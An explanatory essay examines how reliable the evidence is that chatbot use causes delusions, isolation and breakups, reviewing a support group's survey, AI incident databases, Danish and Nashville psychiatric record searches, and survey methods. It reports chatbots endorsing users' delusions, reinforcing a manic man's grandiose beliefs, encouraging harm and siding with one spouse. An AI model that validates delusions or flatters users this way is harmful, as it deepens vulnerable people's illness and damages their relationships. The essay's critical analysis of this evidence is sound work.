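The Human Line Project, a support group for people whose lives went wrong during heavy chatbot use and for their families, has a larger collection. Etienne Brisson, a former business coach from Quebec, set it up after a member of his family had such a crisis and he found almost no help or research, according to an AFP report in Daily Sabah. He gathered the first cases by searching Reddit, writing to about 25 people in the first week and collecting accounts through an online form (Michigan Public, 2026). This was a sensible way to find people who needed help, but it guaranteed selection bias,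 because people whose marriages were unaffected by a chatbot rarely post about it on Reddit.

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the group's survey received 95 reports from people describing their own experience and 90 from partners, relatives and friends. For an analysis that appeared in September 2026, pairs of raters with clinical experience coded all 185. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports (55.1 per cent), isolation in 56.8 per cent and relationship breakdown in 33.0 per cent. In about half of those 102 reports, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs.

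These percentages are shares of the people who filled in a form about harm, so they don't measure how often chatbot users in general become deluded or lose a partner. The researchers describe the findings as preliminary signal detection. The "relationship breakdown" category is also unclear. The raters coded 61 breakdowns but recorded only 48 people as married or in another relationship to begin with. Either the reports often left out that someone had a partner, or some of the breakdowns were with relatives and friends. Eleven reports, all second-hand, mentioned a divorce.

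The form asked for the "type of harm caused", so to answer, respondents had to accept that the chatbot had caused harm. A woman who thinks a chatbot helped her leave a miserable marriage has nothing to enter, and a man who is unsure what ended his marriage will probably enter the divorce anyway. A better form would first ask what changed in the person's life and when, and ask about the chatbot later.

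Two raters guard against one person's careless reading, but their agreement shows only that they understood the text in the same way. Both rely on the same writer's account, and neither has met the person described. If Felix wrote that Nora had cut herself off from everyone, two raters could agree that his report describes isolation even if Nora was having dinner with her sister every week.

The first-hand and second-hand reports differ a great deal, as the table shows. A positive gap means the item was more common in second-hand reports.

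| What the raters coded | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 53.9 |
| Loss of insight (not recognising that one is ill) | 22.1% | 60.0% | 37.9 |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | 28.9 |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 13.8 |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% | 2.2 |
| Chatbot endorsed the person's beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% | −12.3 |
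| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | −20.0 |

Some relatives did write about sicker people, since four of the second-hand reports describe a suicide. But if that were the main reason the reports differ, hospital admissions should differ too, and they hardly do. An admission is also hard for either side to overlook or reinterpret, whereas isolation depends on who is judging. Someone who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day may not feel alone, while their spouse sees a person who has withdrawn from everybody. The users had read the chatbot's replies, which probably explains why they mentioned more often than relatives did that it endorsed their beliefs or encouraged harm.

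The figures probably also depend on who chose to write. A wife whose husband recovered and came home has less reason to contact a support group than one whose marriage ended, and people who still believe in their delusion are unlikely to report it as a harm. The raters also treat anything an account leaves out as not having happened. If a man writes about his mathematical discovery and doesn't mention that his girlfriend left, they record no relationship breakdown.

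The overall figure of 33.0 per cent therefore depends partly on who filled in the form. If 150 of the 185 reports had been first-hand, with the same rates in each group, the figure would have been 24 per cent. With second-hand reports alone, it would have been 48 per cent.

Of the 95 first-hand reporters, 52 already had a psychiatric diagnosis, so many may have been vulnerable before they used a chatbot. The form for second-hand reports had no question about earlier diagnoses, so it is hard to interpret the 53 second-hand reports that the raters coded as a first episode of mental illness.

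The collections also overlap. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that the Human Line Project's first employee was Allan Brooks, whose delusion is one of the Times's best-documented cases. The group has also supplied chat logs to researchers. Harrison Dupré's article on marriages retells the Times's account of a woman, apparently Allyson, who attacked her husband. If a newspaper, a survey and a study of chat logs agree, that may be partly because the same people appear in more than one of them.

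### Blame after a breakup

Felix found Nora's conversations only after she had left. Before then, he might have said that the spring was tiring and Nora was distracted. Now he sees the chatbot as the cause of every tense breakfast since January. This is an example of recall bias, in which people who have suffered a loss search their memories for causes more thoroughly than people who haven't, and remember events in light of the cause they have found. The husband in the Futurism collection also said that his wife had been putting old grievances into ChatGPT "unbeknownst to me at the time", so his account of those four weeks is a reconstruction he made after he had begun to suspect the chatbot.

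Attribution bias concerns whom people blame. Blaming the app spares Felix questions about his own conduct, and in a custody dispute he may also benefit from persuading a judge that Nora acted under a chatbot's influence. Nora will probably say the decision was hers as long as she is content with it, but if she comes to regret it, she too can blame the chatbot. This can affect what they tell a reporter even if neither of them is lying.

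All three accounts of breakups in Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me* come from the partner who blames the chatbot. Claire lived in Canada and had been with John, who lived in England, for three years. She thinks ChatGPT made the relationship seem worse to him than it was. John said the main reason was distance and that she had hastened his decision by reading his conversations with the chatbot, though Bustle gives his side only as she relayed it. He may have been sparing her feelings or defending himself, but three years on different continents is an ordinary reason to separate.

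In another case from the same article, Lindsey borrowed her boyfriend's computer and came across nearly two months of chatbot conversation in which he doubted whether he loved her and criticised her looks. The chatbot had suggested that he consider ending the relationship. She walked out that night, he apologised and blamed "relationship anxiety", and they separated for good a few months later. The chatbot may well have caused this breakup, but perhaps less through its advice than by leaving a written record of his doubts for her to find, as a diary could have done. If so, making the chatbot less sycophantic would not have helped much, but the relationship might have survived, at least for a while, if she had not been able to read the conversation.

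These biases can also hide a chatbot's influence. A user who adopts a chatbot's view of their marriage may believe they reached it themselves and never think to mention the chatbot. A husband who doesn't know that his wife consulted one may blame her mother, her job or himself.

Reporters could reduce the problem by interviewing both partners separately and, before anyone mentions AI, asking each why the relationship ended. Messages sent before the first chatbot conversation would also help, because nobody wrote them to blame the chatbot. If Nora told her sister in November that she was looking at flats, that would count against Felix's theory even if he now remembers things differently.

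Someone could just as easily collect cases in which a chatbot helped. The Week's *How AI chatbots are ending marriages* includes two. The journalist Jessie Hewitson asked ChatGPT for advice whenever she and her husband annoyed each other, and it softened messages she would otherwise have sent in a fury. Emma Bowman and her partner found that it defused some of their disagreements, though it could be quick to take sides. These accounts are also one-sided, and they tell us as little about the average effect as the divorce stories do. But a collection of harmful cases excludes such couples by design, so it cannot show whether chatbots end more relationships than they save.

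### What the stories are good for

Case collections can reveal a new harm long before anyone has rates to compare. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one of the first signs of trouble at OpenAI came in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI was then checking conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress, so it learned of the problem from the emails. Support groups can also notice changes quickly. Brisson told AFP that new cases were still appearing after OpenAI had changed ChatGPT, and that more people were now having such crises with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. This could mean that Grok had become more harmful, or only that more people were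 using it, but either way it gives researchers a reason to investigate Grok.

Doctors have backed up part of what the press reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) interviewed Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist who had admitted a dozen people with psychosis that year after they had spent excessive time talking to AI. Most of them told him about the conversations and showed him transcripts. Sakata's account is stronger evidence than an estranged spouse's because he examined the patients himself and had no stake in a family dispute. He can confirm that they were psychotic and had used chatbots heavily, but he also points out that drugs, trauma and lack of sleep can trigger psychosis. In January 2026 the Times reported on more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists who had told it about their patients' chatbot use. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's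 Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises their responses, including a forensic psychiatrist's two cases among about 30 people she had evaluated the year before. Her figure is unusual in including the total number of people evaluated, though people seen by a forensic psychiatrist are not typical chatbot users.

Stories also suggest how a chatbot might do harm, which a divorce rate cannot. One woman in the Futurism collection said that her husband quoted ChatGPT against their marriage counsellor and then refused to go back. Another received page after page of generated text defending her husband's point of view, until she could no longer talk to him. Researchers can test separately whether a chatbot displaces a human adviser who would have pushed back and whether it makes arguing so easy that the other person gives up.

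The closest thing to a real comparison in the Futurism collection comes from the husband whose marriage fell apart in four weeks. During the divorce, his wife made a large purchase that they had agreed to avoid, and he complained about it to ChatGPT. It told him that she had crossed a major line and what his lawyer should file. The next day, his lawyer told him that the purchase was fine. "I just went down the same spiral," he said. He had taken the same complaint to ChatGPT and his lawyer and got opposite answers. The comparison is imperfect because the lawyer knew the law and the husband had had a night to calm down, but he was admitting a mistake and had little reason to invent it.

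A well-documented case can also disprove a precise claim that something never happens. The car recording disproves the claim that chatbots never take sides in a marriage. Another case disproves the claim that only people with a psychiatric history become deluded during heavy chatbot use. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference…* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market, and ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. A psychiatric ward admitted him and found no drug use or physical illness. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and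 a full-time job.

Østergaard rightly concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It is far better evidence than an angry spouse's account because doctors examined the man and ruled out some of the usual alternative explanations. But someone who claims that chatbots never cause psychosis could still reply that a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood, with or without a family history, and that he might have had one that spring while writing his thesis, even without ChatGPT.

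## What do AI incident databases count?

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, includes Andrew and Allyson, the couple who were divorcing after she came to see an entity called Kael as her true partner. *Incident 1106* lists both among the people harmed, along with a man who reportedly misused ketamine on ChatGPT's advice and another whom police reportedly killed. Its description mentions a user's arrest for domestic violence, probably Allyson's, but not the divorce. The record relies on four articles, three from Futurism and one from The New York Times, and counts all these cases as one incident.

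An incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system is said to have caused or nearly caused harm. An entry may cover one person, several people or a laboratory test in which nobody came to harm, so the number of entries is not a count of people harmed.

### Who decides what goes in

Human editors decide what counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. An editor must identify a specific event, then ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Nora and Felix disagree about the same counterfactual question, but the editor answers it from published sources, which may contain only one spouse's account. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to write "allegedly"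 or "reportedly" where the facts are unproven, and they warn researchers that a record is not a finding about cause.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has language models decide which events count as AI incidents, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event receives the most common label. Another model writes the summary from three of the articles. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

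| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Public documents such as news stories, court filings and official reports | News articles |
| Harm | Many kinds, including psychological harm and near misses | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment |
| Required link | The harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI | AI "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm |
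| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Studies that report a pattern but no specific cases | Filed as "issues" | Can become incidents |

The word "indirectly" covers a wide range of cases. According to the AI-generated explanation in OECD's *ChatGPT Cited in Stalking and Harassment Case Involving Multiple Women* (2025), ChatGPT "did not directly cause the harm", but the case counts because ChatGPT was "a contributing factor".

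A third catalogue, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also has human editors. Because it includes controversies, a public row about a product can qualify without proof that it harmed anyone. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that such databases differ so much in structure and detail that their data is hard to combine. Adding up their totals would also count famous cases more than once.

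The catalogues grow at very different rates. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 records that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, or fewer than two a day. The OECD says in one place that its monitor averages about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it averages about 30.

The counts also depend on what editors happen to look for. At least 15 of the 148 new records concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and worked back through the local press. His group for chatbots and "interpersonal, self-harm, or violence risks" has only 11. These numbers don't show that AI does more harm to Kosovo's politicians than to the world's chatbot users, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as frequencies.

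### Delusions get in more easily than divorces

The AI Incident Database has at least six records that involve delusions. Some are carefully worded. *Incident 1491* (2026), for example, concerns a man in Maine who killed his wife in February 2025 after using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day. Forensic psychologists testified that he had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. According to the record, press reports link ChatGPT to his worsening state but do not establish that it told him to be violent. An editor created the record 15 months after the killing, so a graph of new entries would count the 2025 death in 2026.

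Breakups are much harder to find. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1383* is about Ayrin, the married woman who fell in love with a ChatGPT persona. It records her emotional dependence and her grief whenever the chatbot lost track of their relationship, but it doesn't mention her later request for a divorce or list her husband among those harmed. At least 10 of the 11 records in Atherton's chatbot group are about violence, stalking, suicide, delusions or harm to a child.

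The AI Incident Database's editors can count relatives as victims. Its *ChatGPT users* page shows that they did so for the family of Jacob Irwin, an autistic man who was hospitalized after ChatGPT reportedly validated his theory of faster-than-light travel. Another record, on large-scale mental health crises among ChatGPT users, briefly mentions divorces.

The OECD monitor added at least twelve entries about chatbots and delusions between May 2025 and May 2026, but two of them cover the same man, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025) appeared on 29 August. OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths* (2025) followed a day later and combined his case with a teenager's unrelated suicide. The AI Incident Database records Soelberg's case separately, as *Incident 1204*.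 A case that stays in the news is even more likely to get several entries in the monitor, because the OECD collects articles about an event for only four days and expects its models to classify later ones as a separate event.

At least two OECD entries involve relationships. *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026) lists "family breakdowns" among harms that ChatGPT "directly triggered". *AI Chatbot Romances Undermine Real-Life Relationships Among Young Adults* (2026) is based on a report that one in seven young American adults in committed relationships regularly have secret romantic conversations with chatbots, and that these conversations are linked to less stable relationships. The entry's AI-generated explanation treats the link as proof that harm is "occurring, not just potential", although one of the harms it lists is "potential relationship instability or breakup".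 The link could equally arise because people in unhappy relationships turn to chatbots for company.

Neither catalogue's rules exclude breakups, but both sets of rules make them hard to enter. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, a 2022 paper by McGregor, Paeth and Lam, describes the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident as "eventy". It gives a general story about AI's risks to online relationships as an example of something that is not an incident, because the story had no specific case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that harm with no physical effect is harder to detect and produces less consistent data.

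Suppose Felix wanted to report his separation from Nora to an incident database. An editor would need a date, which could be the evening in January when Nora first opened the app, the week in March when she began to talk about "emotional neglect" or the day in June when she left. The editor would also need a published source, but newspapers don't cover ordinary separations. Estrangement is even harder to record, because a mother may never learn that her son had asked a chatbot about her.

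AI incident databases tend to record damage to a relationship only when something more newsworthy also happens, such as an arrest or a killing. A lack of entries about relationships is therefore not evidence that chatbots rarely damage them.

### How a Danish study became an incident

The OECD entry of 23 February 2026, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, describes a study of psychiatric records in Denmark. According to the entry's summary, the study covered 54,000 patients and found that chatbots "can worsen" symptoms such as delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. Below the summary, text generated by a language model gives the reason for classifying this as an incident: chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

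Within a few lines, the OECD entry changes "can worsen" to "directly led to", and suicidal thoughts to suicides. The researchers searched patients' records for notes that mentioned chatbots, and described the consequences they found only as potentially harmful. The 54,000 figure is the number of patients whose records they searched, not the number who used a chatbot or were harmed by one. The suicides may come from the legal actions that the entry also mentions, which are allegations and not results of the study.

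The OECD's categories probably encouraged the stronger wording. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if AI has led to actual harm, so a model that files a study as an incident has to describe it as a case in which AI led to harm. The AI Incident Database has a better rule for studies. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular events.

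Two months later, the monitor recorded a simulation as an incident. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) covers a study in which researchers tested five chatbots on invented scenarios of psychosis. According to the explanation, the use of Grok "has directly led to harm", but the deluded user was fictional. The results are useful evidence of how Grok replies, but Atherton and McGregor's rules would not normally count a failure as an incident if it occurred only in a test.

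At least four of the twelve OECD entries on delusions are about studies. Anyone who cites the number of entries as evidence that chatbots cause psychosis is therefore relying partly on a language model's interpretation of journalists' accounts of those studies, and would do better to read the studies.

### What drug regulators do with unproven reports

Medicines regulators also collect reports that nobody has proved. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send in suspected side effects, and analysts look for drugs with an unusually high share of reports about one problem. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. To apply it to two chatbots, let a be the number of reports about the first chatbot that describe delusions and b the number that describe anything else. Let c and d be the same two numbers for the second chatbot. Then

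reporting odds ratio = (a/b)/(c/d).

In an invented example, the chatbot Alder has 40 reports of delusions and 160 of other problems, and the chatbot Birch has 10 and 90. The odds ratio is (40/160)/(10/90) = 2.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.07 to 4.71. Because the whole interval is above 1, an analyst might call this a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It doesn't mean that Alder is 2.25 times as likely to make someone delusional.

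The ratio can change a great deal while both chatbots stay exactly as they were.

| What happens | a | b | c | d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 40 | 160 | 10 | 90 | 2.25 |
| A newspaper story about Alder prompts 40 more reports of delusions | 80 | 160 | 10 | 90 | 4.50 |
| Programmers send 90 complaints about faulty code from Birch | 40 | 160 | 10 | 180 | 4.50 |
| Alder's 40 reports of delusions turn out to concern 20 people | 20 | 160 | 10 | 90 | 1.13 |

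The 40 people who write in after the newspaper story may all be telling the truth. But families of Birch users have read no such story, so similar cases involving Birch go unreported. In the last row, relatives, doctors and lawyers had each reported the same people, and most of the signal disappears once an analyst removes the duplicates. The AI Incident Database does this by hand. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), it then had more than 3,000 reports for just over 750 incidents, or about four reports each.

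The formula also leaves out the number of users. If Alder has 10 million users and Birch has 1 million, there are 4 reports of delusions per million Alder users and 10 per million Birch users. By this measure Birch looks 2.5 times as bad as Alder, although the ratio made Alder look worse. Neither comparison can show which chatbot is worse unless users of both are equally likely to report a problem. They probably aren't, since journalists write more about the market leader, and people who have read about a harm are more likely to recognise and report it.

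Calculating the ratio from today's incident databases would be even less reliable. Atherton's list includes records in which Grok misidentified a war photograph and allegedly generated illegal sexual images. Each of these records lowers the share of Grok's entries that concern delusions but doesn't make Grok safer for someone with delusions. Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

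### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report incidents would not depend on press interest, but lawmakers have mostly focused on other dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". The law defines these in terms of catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model, so they do not include a divorce or an ordinary case of AI-associated delusions.

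*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* quotes a broader term, "serious incident", from the European Union's AI Act. The term includes serious harm to a person's health, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital could qualify as harm to health, but a breakup or estrangement would qualify only if someone's health suffered badly as a result.

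Even for psychosis, the company would have to learn of the episode and judge that its chatbot had led to it, directly or indirectly. The company has an interest in deciding that the chatbot had not. The duty would be easier to enforce if it applied whenever a doctor reported a hospital admission after heavy chatbot use, whatever the company thought of the cause.

### A register of digital adverse events

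*Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint on chatbots and mental health, proposes collecting cases of digital adverse events, which it defines as unintended negative outcomes "temporally associated" with the use of a digital system, particularly a chatbot. The outcome may be cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychiatric, so a damaged marriage could count. Whoever classifies an event would describe the type of problem, its presumed mechanism, its severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system.

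Defining events by timing improves on the OECD's approach because a relative could report a case without first claiming to know its cause. Such a register could also reveal new problems early, one of the uses *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives for incident reports. But timing alone would let in most of the roughly 319,000 first psychotic episodes expected among ChatGPT's weekly users each year, even if the chatbot had caused none of them. Asking for a "presumed mechanism" also brings back the guess about cause that the definition avoids. Felix would list sycophancy as the mechanism, while Nora would say there was no adverse event to explain.

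The register would therefore need narrower definitions that stay the same from year to year. For psychosis, it might count first hospital admissions within 30 days of a week in which the person used a chatbot for at least 20 hours. For couples, it might record any separation within six months of one partner first asking a chatbot about the relationship, and assess harm later. Both definitions require dates, which voluntary reports often lack. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analyzed the Human Line Project's 185 reports, had a month and year of onset for only 86.

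Researchers would also need to know how many people use chatbots that heavily, and only the companies have that information. Suppose 2 million people do, and their risk of psychosis is average for adults. About 530 of them would have a first episode in a year even if they didn't use chatbots. If the register received 60 reports, it could be that chatbots had no effect and about one case in nine was reported, or that chatbots doubled the risk and about one in eighteen was reported. Researchers couldn't tell which by collecting more reports of the same kind, so they would have to check a sample of heavy users for unreported cases.

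Staff should contact people again after six months or a year, since a diagnosis can change and a couple can reunite. They should then grade how likely it is that the chatbot contributed. Drug-safety assessors already use grades from "certain" to "unlikely", with a separate grade for reports with too little information to judge. Many reports of breakups would probably get that separate grade, because a register that relies on people to submit reports will seldom have both partners' accounts.

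## What do medical records and surveys that follow users add?

A psychiatric hospital has notes on every patient it treats, including those who would never report a chatbot to anyone. Researchers in Denmark and Tennessee have searched such notes for mentions of AI. Other teams have surveyed the same people two or more times over a year to see whether heavy chatbot use comes before or after a person gets worse.

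Both methods resemble a cohort study, the standard way to measure risk. In a cohort study, researchers record how much everyone in a group uses chatbots before the outcome occurs, follow users and non-users over time, and compare how many of each come to harm. This gives them two numbers:

incidence = new cases / person-years of follow-up

relative risk = incidence among users / incidence among non-users

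Suppose 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 non-users, all with schizophrenia, enter such a study, and 300 of the heavy users and 200 of the non-users relapse within a year. The relative risk is 1.5. The difference could still be due to confounding, but not to hindsight, because the researchers recorded who the heavy users were before anyone relapsed.

Neither of the hospital studies meets this definition, although the American one is labeled a cohort study. A four-wave survey by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn comes close, but it measures loneliness, not delusions or breakups.

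### Ten million notes in Denmark

For the Danish study that the OECD monitor filed as an incident, Søren Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. Of about 10.7 million notes, 181 contained "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of 20 misspellings, and these concerned 126 patients.

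Two researchers read the 181 notes independently and settled doubtful cases by discussion. They judged the notes on 38 patients compatible with harm. The possible harm involved delusions in 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 and eating disorders in 5. Each of the other categories, such as mania, had fewer than 5 patients.

The researchers counted a case as "compatible with harm" if chatbot use potentially contributed to the patient's symptoms, which is a low bar. Their examples included a chatbot being the object of a delusion, which does not necessarily mean that the chatbot did any harm. The group could not describe individual cases because patients might be identifiable, so outsiders cannot check these judgements.

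The search also found patients whom a journalist collecting cases of harm would leave out. Thirty-two seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company, and 20 had used them for practical tasks. These numbers don't show that chatbots help patients about as often as they harm them, because a nurse has more reason to write down that a chatbot agreed with a patient's delusion than that it helped him with a job application.

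In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". The notes certainly missed most users. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 per cent of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, although these covered the general public and chatbot users, not psychiatric patients. If a quarter of the Danish patients did the same, that would be about 13,500 people, fewer than one in a hundred of whom are mentioned in the notes. But the number of people harmed could still be below 38, as the researchers themselves point out, because some or all of those patients might have been just as ill without a chatbot.

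### Twenty-eight patients in Nashville

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville searched their own records after noticing more patients with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson and colleagues began with 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched the notes for AI-related keywords, kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and read the remaining records. This left 73 patients in three groups.

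| | Chatbot use judged to have worsened psychosis | AI in the delusion, no recorded chatbot use | Neutral chatbot use, such as finding recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| In their first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| Previous psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 22 (79%) | 14 (82%) |
| History of outpatient treatment | 24 (86%) | 22 (79%) | 16 (94%) |

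Bergson and colleagues conclude that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that such people find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers". This is plausible, but it partly describes reverse causation, in which the illness leads people to use the chatbot.

The raters most often classed the chatbot as an amplifier (18 of the 28 cases, or 64 per cent), which fits Sheffield's account. They classed it as a catalyst, which sets off psychosis in someone previously healthy, in only 3. Patients in a first episode had therefore not necessarily been well before it. Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 in a first episode had one too. Unless that history includes treatment for the episode itself, most of those 17 were already psychiatric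 patients when they became psychotic.

The gap between 61 and 29 per cent could also have arisen without any special vulnerability. The first group was younger, so age may confound the comparison. Doctors also take a long history from someone who arrives psychotic for the first time and ask what has changed lately, whereas a patient who has had schizophrenia for ten years may get a fifteen-minute medication review. The groups are also so small that the gap would no longer be statistically significant if it narrowed by two patients.

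The 28 patients are 0.013 per cent of everyone who received mental health care at Vanderbilt over more than three years. Bergson and colleagues say this converges with OpenAI's figures, in which 0.07 per cent of users in a given week and 0.01 per cent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the share of users is five times the Vanderbilt figure and covers only one week. The share of messages is closer, but a single patient can send thousands of messages, so the match is probably a coincidence.

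### What staff hear and what they write down

Neither the Danish services nor Vanderbilt asked every patient about chatbots. A case enters the records only if the patient mentions the chatbot or somebody asks, and then only if somebody thinks it is worth noting:

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that staff learn of the chatbot × chance that they write it down

Medical records can show a rise in cases only because staff notice and record more of them, which is called detection bias. Suppose a hospital has 100 cases involving a chatbot every year. In 2023 the staff learn of the chatbot in 10 of them and record it in 5. By 2025 they have read about "AI psychosis" in the newspaper, so they learn of it in 40 cases and record it in 30. The records show a sixfold increase, though the number of cases hasn't changed. The number of Danish notes that mention chatbots did rise over time, and Østergaard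 thinks greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o model in May 2024, but doctors had also heard more about chatbots by then.

Detection bias can make a harmless product look dangerous if staff ask some patients about it more often than others. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 patients with delusions and 1,000 with depression, 300 in each group use chatbots. Because newspapers have linked chatbots to delusions, staff ask 40 per cent of the patients with delusions about chatbot use, but only 5 per cent of those with depression. If everyone answers truthfully, the records will show 120 chatbot users among the patients with delusions and 15 among those with depression. Chatbot use will then look eight times as common in patients with delusions, although it is equally common in both groups.

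Bergson and colleagues could not have calculated a relative risk even with perfect notes, because all 73 of their patients had a psychotic disorder and a mention of AI in their records. Calculating one also requires data on people who used chatbots and stayed well, and on people who became psychotic without using them. The 0.013 per cent figure is not an incidence either, because it omits unrecorded cases and does not account for how long each patient was observed.

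Even a medical note that mentions a chatbot may leave out what was said in the conversations, which matters most. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it. "Talks to ChatGPT in the evenings" could describe a man whose chatbot agrees that his neighbours are poisoning him or one whose chatbot keeps telling him to see a doctor.

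Sheffield wants psychiatrists to ask patients regularly how much and in what way they use AI. If a hospital asked every patient this at the first visit, it could run a cohort study. A study of relapse could be fairly small. If 20 per cent of non-users and 30 per cent of heavy users relapsed within a year, about 300 patients in each group would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

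First episodes of psychosis are so rare that a study of them would have to be far larger. At the average adult rate of 26.6 per 100,000, a group of 10,000 heavy users would have about three first episodes in a year, or five if chatbots doubled the risk, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting a doubling reliably would take roughly 100,000 people in each group. Researchers will therefore probably learn whether chatbots worsen existing psychosis well before they learn whether chatbots trigger it in healthy people.

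### Which came first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

Neither hospital search would have found Nora, because she has no psychiatric diagnosis. A survey could include her, and if she answered it every few months starting the previous autumn, it would record how she felt about Felix before she opened the app.

Researchers often analyse such surveys with a cross-lagged model. Let L be a person's loneliness and U their chatbot use, let i stand for the person and t for the round of the survey. The model consists of two equations:

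L(i, t+1) = a × L(i, t) + b × U(i, t) + other influences

U(i, t+1) = c × U(i, t) + d × L(i, t) + other influences

In words, a person's loneliness in the next round depends on their loneliness now, their chatbot use now and everything else. Their chatbot use in the next round depends on their use now and their loneliness now. If b is positive, people who use chatbots more end up lonelier than others who were equally lonely at the start. If d is positive, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more. Both can be positive, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would each increase the other.

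Comparing people who were equally lonely at the start can make b positive even when chatbots have no effect. Suppose two invented respondents, Ada and Carla, both score 4 out of 7 for loneliness in March. Ada usually scores 6, but her brother was visiting. Carla usually scores 3, but she had a bad month. Ada has always talked to chatbots more than Carla, and suppose this affects neither of them. By July Ada is back at 6 and Carla at 3. The model includes only their March scores and their chatbot use, so some of the July difference shows up as an effect of Ada's heavier use.

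*Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*, which explains this weakness before studying Chinese students, notes that differences between people and changes within a person can even point in opposite directions. The usual remedy is to give each person their own average:

L(i, t) = i's usual loneliness + deviation in round t

U(i, t) = i's usual chatbot use + deviation in round t

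The researcher then fits the two cross-lagged equations to the deviations alone, which is the random-intercept version of the model. The researcher now tests whether Ada is lonelier than usual in July if she talked to chatbots more than usual in March, rather than comparing her with Carla. According to *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models*, this adjusts for every stable difference with a constant influence, including differences that nobody measured. For example, this method would adjust for Ada's shyness, provided her shyness affects her to the same degree all year.

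A confounder that changes during the survey remains a problem. If Ada becomes depressed in February, she may talk to chatbots more in March and withdraw from her friends by July, even if the chatbot played no part in the withdrawal. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* warns that, for this reason, the random-intercept model does not allow strong causal conclusions. It adds that the model needs at least three rounds of data.

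### Folk and Dunn's four rounds

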